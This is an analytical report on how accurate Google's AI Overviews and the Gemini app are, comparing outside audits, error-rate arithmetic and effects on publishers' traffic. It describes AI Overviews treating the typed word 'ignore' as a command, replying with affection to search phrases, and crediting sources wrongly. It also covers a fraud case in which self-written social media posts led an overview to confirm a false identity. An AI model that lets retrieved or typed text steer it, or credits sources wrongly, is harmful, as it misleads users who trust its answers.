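This makes a strict check practical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and that a check blocks 90% of the bad answers and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. It blocks 36 bad answers and 48 good ones. Of the 916 answers that remain, 4 are bad, which lowers the rate of serious errors from 4% to about 0.4%. The 48 people who lost a good answer still get a page of results, whereas a chatbot that refused to answer would have left them with nothing. This advantage shrinks as Search becomes more conversational, because someone who asks a follow-up question in AI Mode expects a reply.

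According to Search Engine Journal, a Google engineer named Todorovic said that the generative features go through the same testing before release as every other change to Search. Human raters use published quality guidelines to compare the new version with the current one side by side. Google tests thousands of changes a year this way.

Side-by-side tests are good at showing which of two versions people prefer, but they don't measure how often either is wrong. If raters miss the same errors in both versions, those errors don't affect the result. Google found in 2023 that evaluators overlooked more errors in fluent answers, so a more fluent version could win such a comparison while being less accurate. The LaMDA researchers also used crowdworkers, but they published a groundedness score of 73.2%, which anyone could criticise or try to beat with a later system.

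### Drafting first and searching first

LaMDA, by contrast, drafted a reply from memory first, then wrote a query to check the draft, read the result and revised. Searching first is more natural for a question such as Rafael Nadal's age, because the model never has to replace an outdated number.

Searching before the model writes an answer also keeps the model's invented claims, such as LaMDA's connection between Rosalie Gascoigne and Joan Miró, out of the search query. The query is based on the user's question instead, but that can also contain a false assumption. Searching for how many rocks to eat returns pages that treat eating rocks as normal, and searching for when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon could return pages that assume he did.

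On the other hand, LaMDA drafted an answer before it saw any page, so a surprising search result would conflict with the draft. A model that first reads a recommendation to put glue in pizza sauce has no earlier answer to compare it with. A draft also contains specific claims to look up. For example, "Did Gascoigne influence Miró?" is easier to check than "What is good about Gascoigne's sculptures?"

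LaMDA sent one query at a time and could base the next on the last result. Google describes fan-out queries as "concurrent", which is faster but means that no query can use the others' results. In the lawn example, a person who had just read about the spring treatment might next search for whether it harms grass seed, which none of the three related searches covers.

Google now also checks an answer after writing it, so the contrast is not absolute. A system that retrieves, writes and then checks can gain some of the benefits of both orders, but it needs more computing and takes longer to respond. How much it gains depends on whether the final check looks for new evidence, as LaMDA's did, or only rereads the pages used to write the answer.

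### "The feeling is mutual"

When people type searches and messages into the same box, the system has to distinguish between the two. In June 2026, Mehta recalled that AI Overviews had misinterpreted words such as "ignore" and "remember" in May. Someone who types "ignore" into a search engine most likely wants a definition, but the system treated the word as a command.

An older search engine could hardly have made this mistake, because it treated whatever the user typed as words to match. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "ignore" can be read as either a word to look up or an instruction. More context usually makes the intent clear, as in "ignore meaning", but many searches are only a word or two long.

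In June a Reddit user reported searching for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase. The AI Overview replied that "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried the same search and similar phrases and got a mixture of affectionate replies, explanations and songs with matching titles. Generic phrases seemed more likely to produce affectionate replies. The ordinary results below the reply still explained the phrase.

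Google had decided in 2023 that generated answers in Search should have no persona, so these replies look like a return of behaviour it had tried to exclude. The cause is less clear. The model may have answered as a chatbot would, without using any web page. Or it may have followed the documented steps and drawn on websites that suggest replies to "you mean a lot to me", which could well include "the feeling is mutual". In that case, the failure was presenting a suggested reply as the system's own.

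Mehta also sent the phrases to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three were more restrained than Search, thanking the user without showing affection. Claude and ChatGPT also pointed out that they were AI, while Gemini did so only with its Pro model. This was one journalist's informal test, but it suggests that the merger had not simply brought the Gemini app's conversational style into Search. Chatbot developers expect declarations of love and can train for them, whereas a system that has to summarise web pages for nearly every kind of query may have had less preparation for such messages.

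Mehta worried about people becoming emotionally dependent on AI. That risk seems small when there is only a single line above a list of results, but larger now that the user can continue in a box below that line. Google had acknowledged the May fault but had not released a fix by mid-June.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can open the links in an answer and check whether the pages support it. Researchers can do this for thousands of questions and compare the linked pages with ordinary search results. Site owners can also see in Search Console how often their pages appear in generated answers, how many people click and, for groups of related searches, what share of responses link to them. They can use this data to test whether Google's eligibility rules work as described.

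Nobody outside Google can tell from a finished answer which snippets the model received, which pages it ignored or what a check removed. According to the consultancy Resoneo (2026), the only part of Google that displays its retrieval process is Web Guide, an optional feature for American users that sorts results into themes. Personalized answers will make auditing harder still, because a researcher with a new account may not see what another user sees.

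The most useful missing fact is how often the answers are wrong, and the CMA considered asking Google for it. Google argued that such information was commercially sensitive and useful only to publishers who wanted to manipulate its systems. In its *Publisher CR final decision*, the CMA dropped its reference to factuality metrics and required Google only to explain the steps it takes to "ensure and measure" factuality. The CMA reasoned that generated answers can never be completely accurate, and that publishing a figure for Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage because nobody could compare it with rivals' figures. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than those rivals.

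The point about comparison is fair for competition but weaker for people who use Search. Whatever the error rate elsewhere, they would be more likely to check an answer if one in ten were wrong than if one in a hundred were. The lack of evidence against Google is also partly a result of the secrecy, since only Google can measure errors across the real questions people ask it.

Google must send the CMA a confidential report with detailed metrics every six months for the first year, and the CMA expects to have Google publish a summary. The regulator decided against an independent audit at the start, though it can order one later. It also rejected a formal complaints process for misattributed content, because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the several billion websites in its index. Publishers who find a mistake can withdraw the page or use the thumbs-down button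 under the answer, though they can't see what Google does with the ratings.

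## How often Google's generated answers are wrong or unsupported

Google keeps the error rate of its Search answers confidential, so most public figures come from outside auditors, and they vary widely. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, while a later audit of health answers put the unsupported share at about 43%. All the audits predate Google's November 2026 announcement of its Gemini 4 update to Search, so none describes exactly what users see now.

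### Questions with one right answer

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building and checking AI models, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, gives the results of 4,326 searches. In October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

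Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and downloaded the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, checked each sentence of the overview against the linked passages. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it also got another fact wrong.

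The links became less useful as the answers improved. In October, the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers. By February that share had risen to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

October: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. More users were getting the right answer, but fewer could confirm it from the links.

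One overview wrongly said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him.

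The article also says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million, so the estimate seems to be based on every search producing an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7% of the searches they tried. At that rate, the total would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour. Even this figure is rough, because the 9% error rate comes from deliberately difficult questions rather than from everything people search for.

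### Google's objections and its own figure

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the test had "serious holes" because OpenAI's question set contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

Errors in the question set are more likely to make overviews look worse than better, since a correct overview counts as wrong when the answer key is wrong. The effect is probably small. Google has made a corrected set with about a quarter of the questions, and Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points.

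Google's point about typical searches is stronger. Few people ask when a cellist joined a hall of fame, and overviews may well do better on easier questions. They could also do worse on questions without a single correct answer, which this test leaves out. Google could settle this by testing a random sample of real searches, but it has not published such a test.

Many readers of the article also asked how one AI model can judge another. Oumi answered that people had checked samples of the verdicts and that its estimates allowed for the judges' errors. Oumi's checking model, HallOumi++, made almost no mistakes on a sample of 25 accurate overviews. This result is reassuring, but the sample is small and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its model works.

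According to The Star, Google's own published test found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, compared with 9% in Oumi's test. Google said its test measured the model alone, and that AI Overviews are more accurate because they use search results. This fits Google's earlier tests, in which search tools improved a Gemini model's factual answers. But the difference between 28% and 9% is only a rough guide to how much search helps, unless both tests used similar questions.

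Google may also generate a new answer each time someone searches, so the same question can get a correct answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. A score of 91% could mean that about nine questions in ten always get a correct answer, or that every question gets a correct answer about nine times in ten. Asking again would help only in the second case.

Google tells users in the fine print under each overview to double-check. But in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who covers AI, describes usually typing in a question and trusting whatever the AI answers.

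### What people were searching for

Xu and colleagues came closer to real use by taking their searches from Google Trends, which lists searches that are popular or rising quickly. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 of these into Google from the United States, each time using a fresh browser with no search history. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, including 84% of "how" questions, but for only 9.5% of other searches.

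Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, each stating a single fact. It then compared each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited. The table shows the results, with examples from the study.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
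| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The Oscars ceremony should end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gives 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page says it loops around without entering orbit) |
| Not found in the cited pages | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

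Altogether, 4.1% of the claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages. Many of the claims in the second group were probably still true. The contradictions are more serious because the overview links to a page as evidence for a claim that the page contradicts.

The true rate for these searches was probably below 11%. The researchers could not read posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites, so they counted a claim as unsupported if its only support was there. About 60% of the claims that were contradicted or missing came from overviews citing at least one such site. If the unread posts supported all of them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather answers were also hard to check, because the temperatures on a forecast page had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. The climate category, which was mostly weather searches,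 had a support rate of only 48%.

Two people checked 100 overviews by hand and found that the model had missed about 17% of the facts, so those facts were not tested and could contain further errors. People agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts on the claims the model did find, and the other two were too lenient.

Trending searches are also an unusual mix of topics. Half of the study's searches were about sports, and only 278 of the 55,393 were about health, so the 11% figure describes answers about matches, celebrities and news events better than answers about health.

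### Sources missing from the first page

Of the websites that overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that Google selects sources for overviews separately from its ordinary ranking.

Query fan-out could produce the same pattern without a separate ranking. In the weedy lawn example, Google also searches for ways to prevent weeds. A page about spring treatments might come first in that search and fortieth in the search the user typed. The overview would cite the page, but the user would never see it among the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues could compare the citations only with results for the original search, because Google doesn't show the related searches behind an overview. Both explanations may be partly right.

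The cited websites missing from the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than those that appeared there, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1 based on ratings of news sites. The missing websites also included far fewer social media posts.

Overviews as a whole cited websites with an average credibility score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the results on the first page. But the top three results averaged 0.753, slightly more than the overviews for the same searches, so people who used to read only the first few links have not gained better sources.

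### Health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested much harder searches. In mid-September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions into Google, which showed overviews for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a test OpenAI built for chatbots, and half were longer than 31 words. For each question, doctors had written criteria that added points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for misleading statements. The researchers had no medical training, so they used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. In an earlier comparison, it had agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another.

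The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, losing the rest mostly for leaving things out rather than for being wrong. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, and even the lost accuracy points were mostly for missing content. The doctors had written their lists with longer chatbot replies in mind, which put short summaries at a disadvantage. Still, omissions can be dangerous in medicine, as with the 2024 overview about edible mushrooms.

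The doctors had listed specific inaccurate or harmful statements to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one. One example of such a mistake is recommending blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% rate covers only questions where doctors could foresee a mistake, so it is probably higher than the rate for all health searches. However, Google could also have tested its answers to these questions in advance more easily than its answers to others.

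The results looked much better when the scoring list asked only whether an overview contained false information, a check that 93.4% passed. But among the overviews that passed and were also checked for a specific mistake, 28% made that mistake. A grader who doesn't know what to look for can easily miss a plausible medical error.

Of the 413 overviews for questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% recommended it with the right urgency, and about 21 did not.

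Users need citations more on high-risk questions, but 17.6% of the overviews for those questions had none, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Part of the difference came from long questions. Among short, single questions, the shares were 7.5% for high-risk and 4.3% for low-risk.

Where overviews did cite pages, they included only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. The top five results also scored slightly better on four of six measures of credibility. Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Xu and colleagues that overviews cite more credible websites. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the overviews' advantage in the earlier study disappeared when Xu and colleagues looked only at the top five results.

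### When two answers on one page disagree

For an earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google in April 2025 for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. For 322 of them, the page showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a short extract from one website. People compared the two with each other, without an answer key, and found them inconsistent in about a third of cases.

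Most of the conflicts were over numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, or over conditions and risks that only one answer mentioned. Direct contradictions, where one answer said yes and the other no, made up 1.8% of the pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so it can't test Reid's claim that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets.

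Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised the user to see a health professional. Leaving out that advice matters more for some questions than for others. Someone asking when babies start to crawl doesn't need a doctor, for example, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when such advice is necessary.

They also found 157 overviews that Google had generated and placed in the page's code but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of visible overviews, and they conflicted with the snippet about twice as often. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. This is some of the best outside evidence that Google's checks remove bad answers before users see them. Audits of visible overviews therefore measure the model and the filter together.

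### News questions in the Gemini app

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of the Gemini app, found a significant problem in 76% of Gemini's answers about the news, compared with 30% to 37% for three rival chatbots. For the study, run by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the four chatbots and judged 2,709 of their answers from May and June 2025.

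Gemini's poor result came almost entirely from sourcing problems. Journalists found significant ones in 72% of its answers, compared with at most 24% for any other chatbot, so users had a much harder time checking what Gemini said. The four chatbots were nearly equal in accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a source incorrectly or in a way that could not be verified. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it wrote "according to CBC News" and supplied five links, none of them to CBC News. The wording of the questions probably contributed. Each began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded to this only by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Few ordinary users begin a question that way, so the 72%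 figure is probably too high for everyday use.

Some of the factual errors could have misled any reader. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested the user might have got it from a science fiction film. But two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. In another answer, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as evidence, as the AI Overview had done with the article about eating rocks.

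The results depended heavily on the questions. Not counting sourcing problems, the four chatbots had significant problems in 47% of their answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. AI Overviews can also be out of date. The Star describes a Toronto man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the overview was that there were no credible reports of his death, and it appeared directly above a newspaper headline about it.

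The broadcasters were judging how chatbots used their own work, and they have an interest in keeping readers who might otherwise rely on a chatbot. Their figures are also old, from tests of the free version of Gemini when it ran on the 2.5 Flash model. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 46% to 25% in about six months, though sourcing had hardly improved. *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, The News International's report on the study, repeated an earlier statement on Gemini's website welcoming feedback.

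### Why 11% and 43% can both be right

Agnoli and colleagues found many more unsupported statements than Xu and colleagues, and the subject of the questions doesn't explain the difference. Health was the best-supported category in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, although this figure comes from only 74 overviews.

More importantly, the studies differed in which pages could count as support. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages cited for that statement, and they left statements without a citation out of the calculation.

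In a hypothetical example, an overview about keeping hens in winter makes ten statements, each containing one fact, and the auditors can read every page it cites.

| Number of statements | What the pages contain | Any cited page counts | Only the statement's own pages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The statement's own link supports it | Supported | Supported |
| 2 | Its own link doesn't support it, but another page cited in the overview does | Supported | Unsupported |
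| 3 | It has no link, but a page cited elsewhere in the overview supports it | Supported | Left out |
| 1 | It has a link, but no cited page supports it | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The share of unsupported statements in the same overview can be 10% or 43%, depending on which cited pages the auditors count. If they count any page cited in the overview, one statement in ten is unsupported. If they count only the pages cited for each statement, they can score seven statements, and three of those are unsupported.

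These numbers were chosen to be close to the published ones, so they show only that the rules could explain the gap. Both rules are reasonable. Accepting any cited page is a better way to find out whether the system invented a claim. Accepting only the pages cited for that statement better reflects the experience of a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence to find the evidence.

In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Counting them as failures would have made the result much worse, though checking them against the other cited pages might have improved it.

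The checking models also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an earlier, public version of Oumi's model, which found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements. When people checked 100 statements, they found that HallOumi was too strict. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers used these rates to correct the result:

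Corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The estimate of 56.7% supported and 43.3% unsupported depends on a sample of 100, so the supported share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were also more complex than those in the earlier study. In their data, however, complexity made only a modest difference. Before correction, support fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and was about 50% for short questions. A two-word search about a football match might still be easier to answer from a single page than even a short medical question.

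Other differences between the studies, though, probably narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues counted claims against Google when the only evidence was on a page they couldn't read, whereas Agnoli and colleagues excluded such claims. They also treated a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement, and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support.

LaMDA's groundedness score of 73.2% shows how misleading it would be to put all these results on one scale.

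| Test | What the testers scored | Where support could come from | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | Whole replies that made claims | Anything a crowdworker could find by searching | 73.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Single facts | Any page cited in the overview | 89.0% |
| Oumi, 2026 | Single claims | The passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 2026 | Paragraphs or bullet points with a citation | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% |

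This table does not justify concluding that the rate rose from LaMDA's 73% to 89%, or that it fell to 57%. LaMDA was scored on whole answers, and Xu and colleagues' data give a very different result when scored that way. Only 41.9% of the overviews they could check had support for every claim, because a typical overview made about a dozen claims and one unsupported claim was enough for it to fail.

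### Right without support, and supported but wrong

Agnoli and colleagues expected overviews with better-supported statements to be more accurate, but found no such relationship. The correlation between support and the doctors' combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the possible points and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

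The test could have missed a weak relationship. Each overview had only about four statements that the researchers could score, and the checking model's scores differed from people's on about one statement in five. Random errors like these push a correlation towards zero. The overviews also lost most of their points for leaving things out, which a better link can't fix. For short, single questions alone, the correlation was still only 0.06.

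Oumi's results also suggest that accuracy did not depend mainly on sticking to the linked passages. When Google moved to Gemini 3, correct answers became more common, but a smaller share of them was fully supported by those passages.

An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. As a joke, the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and described a championship in South Dakota that never took place. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first and cited his invented victory. An audit that only compares claims with cited pages would have scored that answer as a success. Adriance said that Google's protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is a fair description of the hot-dog search, but a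 company could use the same trick to promote its own product in searches that real customers make.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. The cited pages may be out of date or disagree with the doctors. Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, so that the retrieved pages make little difference. Or the system may write an answer first and then look for pages that seem to match it. Google's description of how it adds links does not rule out this last explanation.

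To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same Gemini model the same questions with and without search results, and have doctors score both sets of answers. Users can't turn retrieval off in an AI Overview, so only Google can run that test on the version it uses in Search.

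## What integration into Search changes: caution, money and legal responsibility

Google decides for each search whether to show an AI Overview. That decision can affect how many wrong answers people see as much as the model's quality does.

### When to answer and when to stay silent

The number of wrong answers is a product:

Wrong answers = searches × share answered × error rate

In this invented example, Google switches to a more accurate model and, because it trusts the new model more, shows overviews twice as often.

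| Model | Searches | Share answered | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000,000 | 10% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Newer | 1,000,000 | 20% | 3% | 6,000 |

The newer model is better, yet people see 1,000 more wrong answers. To keep that number from rising, Google would have had to limit its answers to about 16.7% of searches. The extra answers may also be riskier, because a cautious rollout starts with the questions the system handles best.

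More wrong answers don't necessarily mean more misinformed people, though, because without an overview some people would have chosen a bad page from the links or misread a good one. Suppose the newer model answers 100,000 searches that the older one didn't answer, gets 4% of them wrong, and everyone believes it. The overviews prevent 2,000 mistakes if the links would have misled 6% of those people, but add 2,000 if the links would have misled only 2%. The audits of AI Overviews tested the answers, not what people would have believed without them, so they don't show which case is closer to reality.

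Google says it shows overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds them back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Xu and colleagues, who quote this policy, point out that Google doesn't publish the criteria. In their sample of trending searches, overviews appeared less often for searches about politics (7.5%) and law and government (9.6%) than overall (13.7%), which fits a policy of caution.

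Other results fit it less well. Overviews appeared for 26.6% of the health searches in that sample, and for nearly all the longer health questions that Agnoli and colleagues tried. On 2 April 2026, the day NASA launched its Artemis II mission, overviews appeared for 32.1% of all the trending searches, although a launch is a rapidly evolving topic. Beauty and fashion had the lowest rate of any category, 3.5%, although it needs little special caution.

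The wording of searches probably explains part of this pattern. Overviews appeared for 3.4% of two-word searches but 58.1% of those with six or more words. If most trending political searches are just the names of politicians, overviews would be rare for them even without a policy on politics. Researchers would have to compare searches of the same length and form on different topics to measure the policy's effect.

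Xu and colleagues also found no clear link between how often overviews appeared in a category and how well the cited pages supported them. The test covered only 19 categories, so it could easily have missed a link, but it provides no evidence that Google has limited overviews to the subjects where they are best supported.

### The price of another check

A system can also reduce errors by running more searches for each answer, using a larger model or adding another round of checking. Each of these takes more computing power, and Google had chosen a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed less.

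*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked how a panel of people used Google and found that about 18% of searches produced an overview. At five trillion searches a year, that would be 900 billion overviews. The table shows what an extra check on each overview would cost at three invented prices, and compares that cost with Google's annual search revenue, estimated as four times the $63.35 billion from the third quarter of 2026.

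| Price of one check | Cost per year | Share of search revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 cents | $90 million | 0.04% |
| 0.1 cents | $900 million | 0.4% |
| 1 cent | $9 billion | 3.6% |

Google could easily afford to check every overview at the lowest price, but at the highest it would have a strong reason to check selectively. For instance, checking only the riskiest 5% of overviews at a cent each would cost $450 million a year. Google could also check the answer to a common question once and reuse it, although that doesn't work for news, weather or personalised answers.

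Time may be the tighter limit. If three searches take 0.2 seconds each, they take 0.2 seconds in total when run together and 0.6 when run one after another, as LaMDA did. Checking the finished text adds to the wait unless the system shows the answer first and corrects it later. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people preferred overviews to ordinary results because the overviews were quick and clear. A slow overview would lose much of that appeal, since the links are already on the page.

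The case for speed is weaker when a mistake could hurt someone. A person asking about a drug dose would probably accept two more seconds for a better answer. Google doesn't publish how much computing it spends on different kinds of question, so outsiders can't tell whether it spends more on risky ones. In the health audit, overviews lacked citations more often when the question was risky, which is a discouraging sign.

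### Whether people check the sources

Google tells people on its help page to check important information in more than one place, but few do so by opening the links in the overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

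If one overview in ten is wrong and people click on sources equally often for right and wrong answers, 1,000 visits include 100 wrong answers, and someone opens a cited page for one of them. That person still has to find the relevant passage and notice that it contradicts the overview.

The 1% understates checking in some ways, because people can also compare an overview with the extracts in the results below it, without clicking, or run another search. Some answers, such as when a football match starts, often aren't worth checking. Most visits to pages without overviews also ended without a click on a result, so people often didn't read the sources even when there was no overview. The study is observational, so it can't show that overviews caused the lower rate of clicking. Overviews appear mostly on questions, and a question with a short answer may not need a click anyway.

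It is harder to measure how much people believe what they read. Xu and colleagues mention a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. This shows that the summaries influenced people, but an accurate summary should change some minds too. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted language models as much as doctors, and other work suggesting that citations make a model's answer look credible. Links that hardly anyone opens could therefore raise trust without leading to much checking.

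People who ask full questions see overviews most often. Xu and colleagues suspect that these people tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since someone who knows the field can type the technical terms that lead to the right page. If they are right, Google shows its generated answers most often to people who are less able to notice an error.

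Integration may also lead people to trust the overview because they already trust Search. Over the years, people learned that the top of Google's page, where the overview now appears, was usually a good place to look. Bard had to earn trust on its own website, where it was labeled an experiment. But none of these studies separates trust in Google from trust in AI. An experiment could do so by showing people the same paragraph with and without Google's name and page design.

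### What Search adds to a chatbot

The case for integration is that a search engine already has much of what a truthful chatbot needs. Google has spent decades ranking pages and filtering spam, and it can learn from what people do after billions of searches.

AI Overviews show their sources, which Bard seldom did at its launch, and those sources give this argument some support. Xu and colleagues found that sites without strong editorial control, such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, made up 14.2% of the links in overviews but 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. The share was lower in overviews in all 19 categories. The cited pages supported the largest share of claims in health and politics, where errors can do the most damage. Xu and colleagues take these patterns as signs of deliberate investment in quality.

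A chatbot can use a search engine's ranking without appearing on the results page. LaMDA's research version had a search system in 2022, and Google could have given Bard access to its ranked pages and spam filters. Integration into Search lets Google leave out the answer and show only the links. It also brings far more feedback, though people can report only the mistakes they notice.

A criminal case from 2026 shows how these defences can fail. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI accuses an Oregon man and an accomplice of taking about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. According to the FBI, the man met women through dating apps, often posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and the pair persuaded them to put money into fake investments. On Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, he also claimed to be an injured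 49ers player.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he really played for the 49ers. He also shared screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

He may have written the posts for the women, not to mislead Google, and discovered the overview later. Either way, ranking could do little, because hardly anyone else had written about him and there were no better pages to prefer. This was a data void, like the question about eating rocks, and Google's policy for data voids is to give no answer.

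A list of links would have been less convincing, because the women would have seen an Instagram account and a LinkedIn profile, both of which people write about themselves. The overview made his claims seem to come from Google. The women had followed the usual advice to look things up and found a false answer. The system could have detected the lie by looking for his name on the team's published list of players, which would have tested the claim itself rather than how well the pages matched the search.

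### Who loses the clicks

Publishers let Google copy and index their pages because Google sends them visitors. An AI overview uses those pages but may leave the reader with no reason to visit them.

The best evidence that overviews cause websites to lose visitors comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues summarise. Agarwal and Sen randomly chose which participants saw overviews, so the kind of question can't explain the difference between those who saw them and those who didn't. Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Participants who saw overviews did not report being more satisfied.

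The result on satisfaction is awkward for Google because Reid had said at the launch that people with AI Overviews were more satisfied with their results. Both findings could be true, since Google may have used different questions or people, or measured satisfaction differently. But Google didn't publish its test, and the experiment came from outside the company. If people are no more satisfied, it is harder to justify the lost clicks by saying that the service has improved. The overviews could still have saved people time without changing how they rated the results.

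Xu and colleagues also cite a study estimating that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The trade body Digital Content Next surveyed large publishers and found that the median publisher's traffic from Google Search was down 10% on the year before, over eight weeks in mid-2025. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These two cases don't show how common such large losses are, and a site can lose readers for several reasons at once.

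Reid replied to such claims in August 2025. She wrote that total clicks from Google Search to websites were roughly the same as a year earlier, and that clicks had become slightly more valuable because fewer people went straight back to the results. She criticised outside reports for relying on flawed methods or isolated examples, but published no figures of her own.

Her statement and the experiment's result can both be true. Suppose that overviews appear on 18% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 38%, and that all searches would otherwise bring equally many clicks. Total clicks then fall by about 7% (0.18 × 0.38 ≈ 0.07), and a 7% or 8% increase in the number of searches would offset that fall. Even with a stable total, a website that depends on "how to" questions, most of which now trigger an overview, could lose nearly a third of its visitors from Search.

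### Advertising on both sides

Visitors matter to publishers largely because advertisers pay to reach them. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. The true share is higher, because they counted every social media and video page as having none. The share ranged from 63% of cited pages about hobbies and leisure to 28% for health and 27% for travel and transport. Many travel and health sites earn money from subscriptions or direct sales instead, but they need visitors too. Overviews cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often than any other website.

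Google's advertisements still appeared on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview, so the researchers say Google keeps its income while publishers lose theirs.

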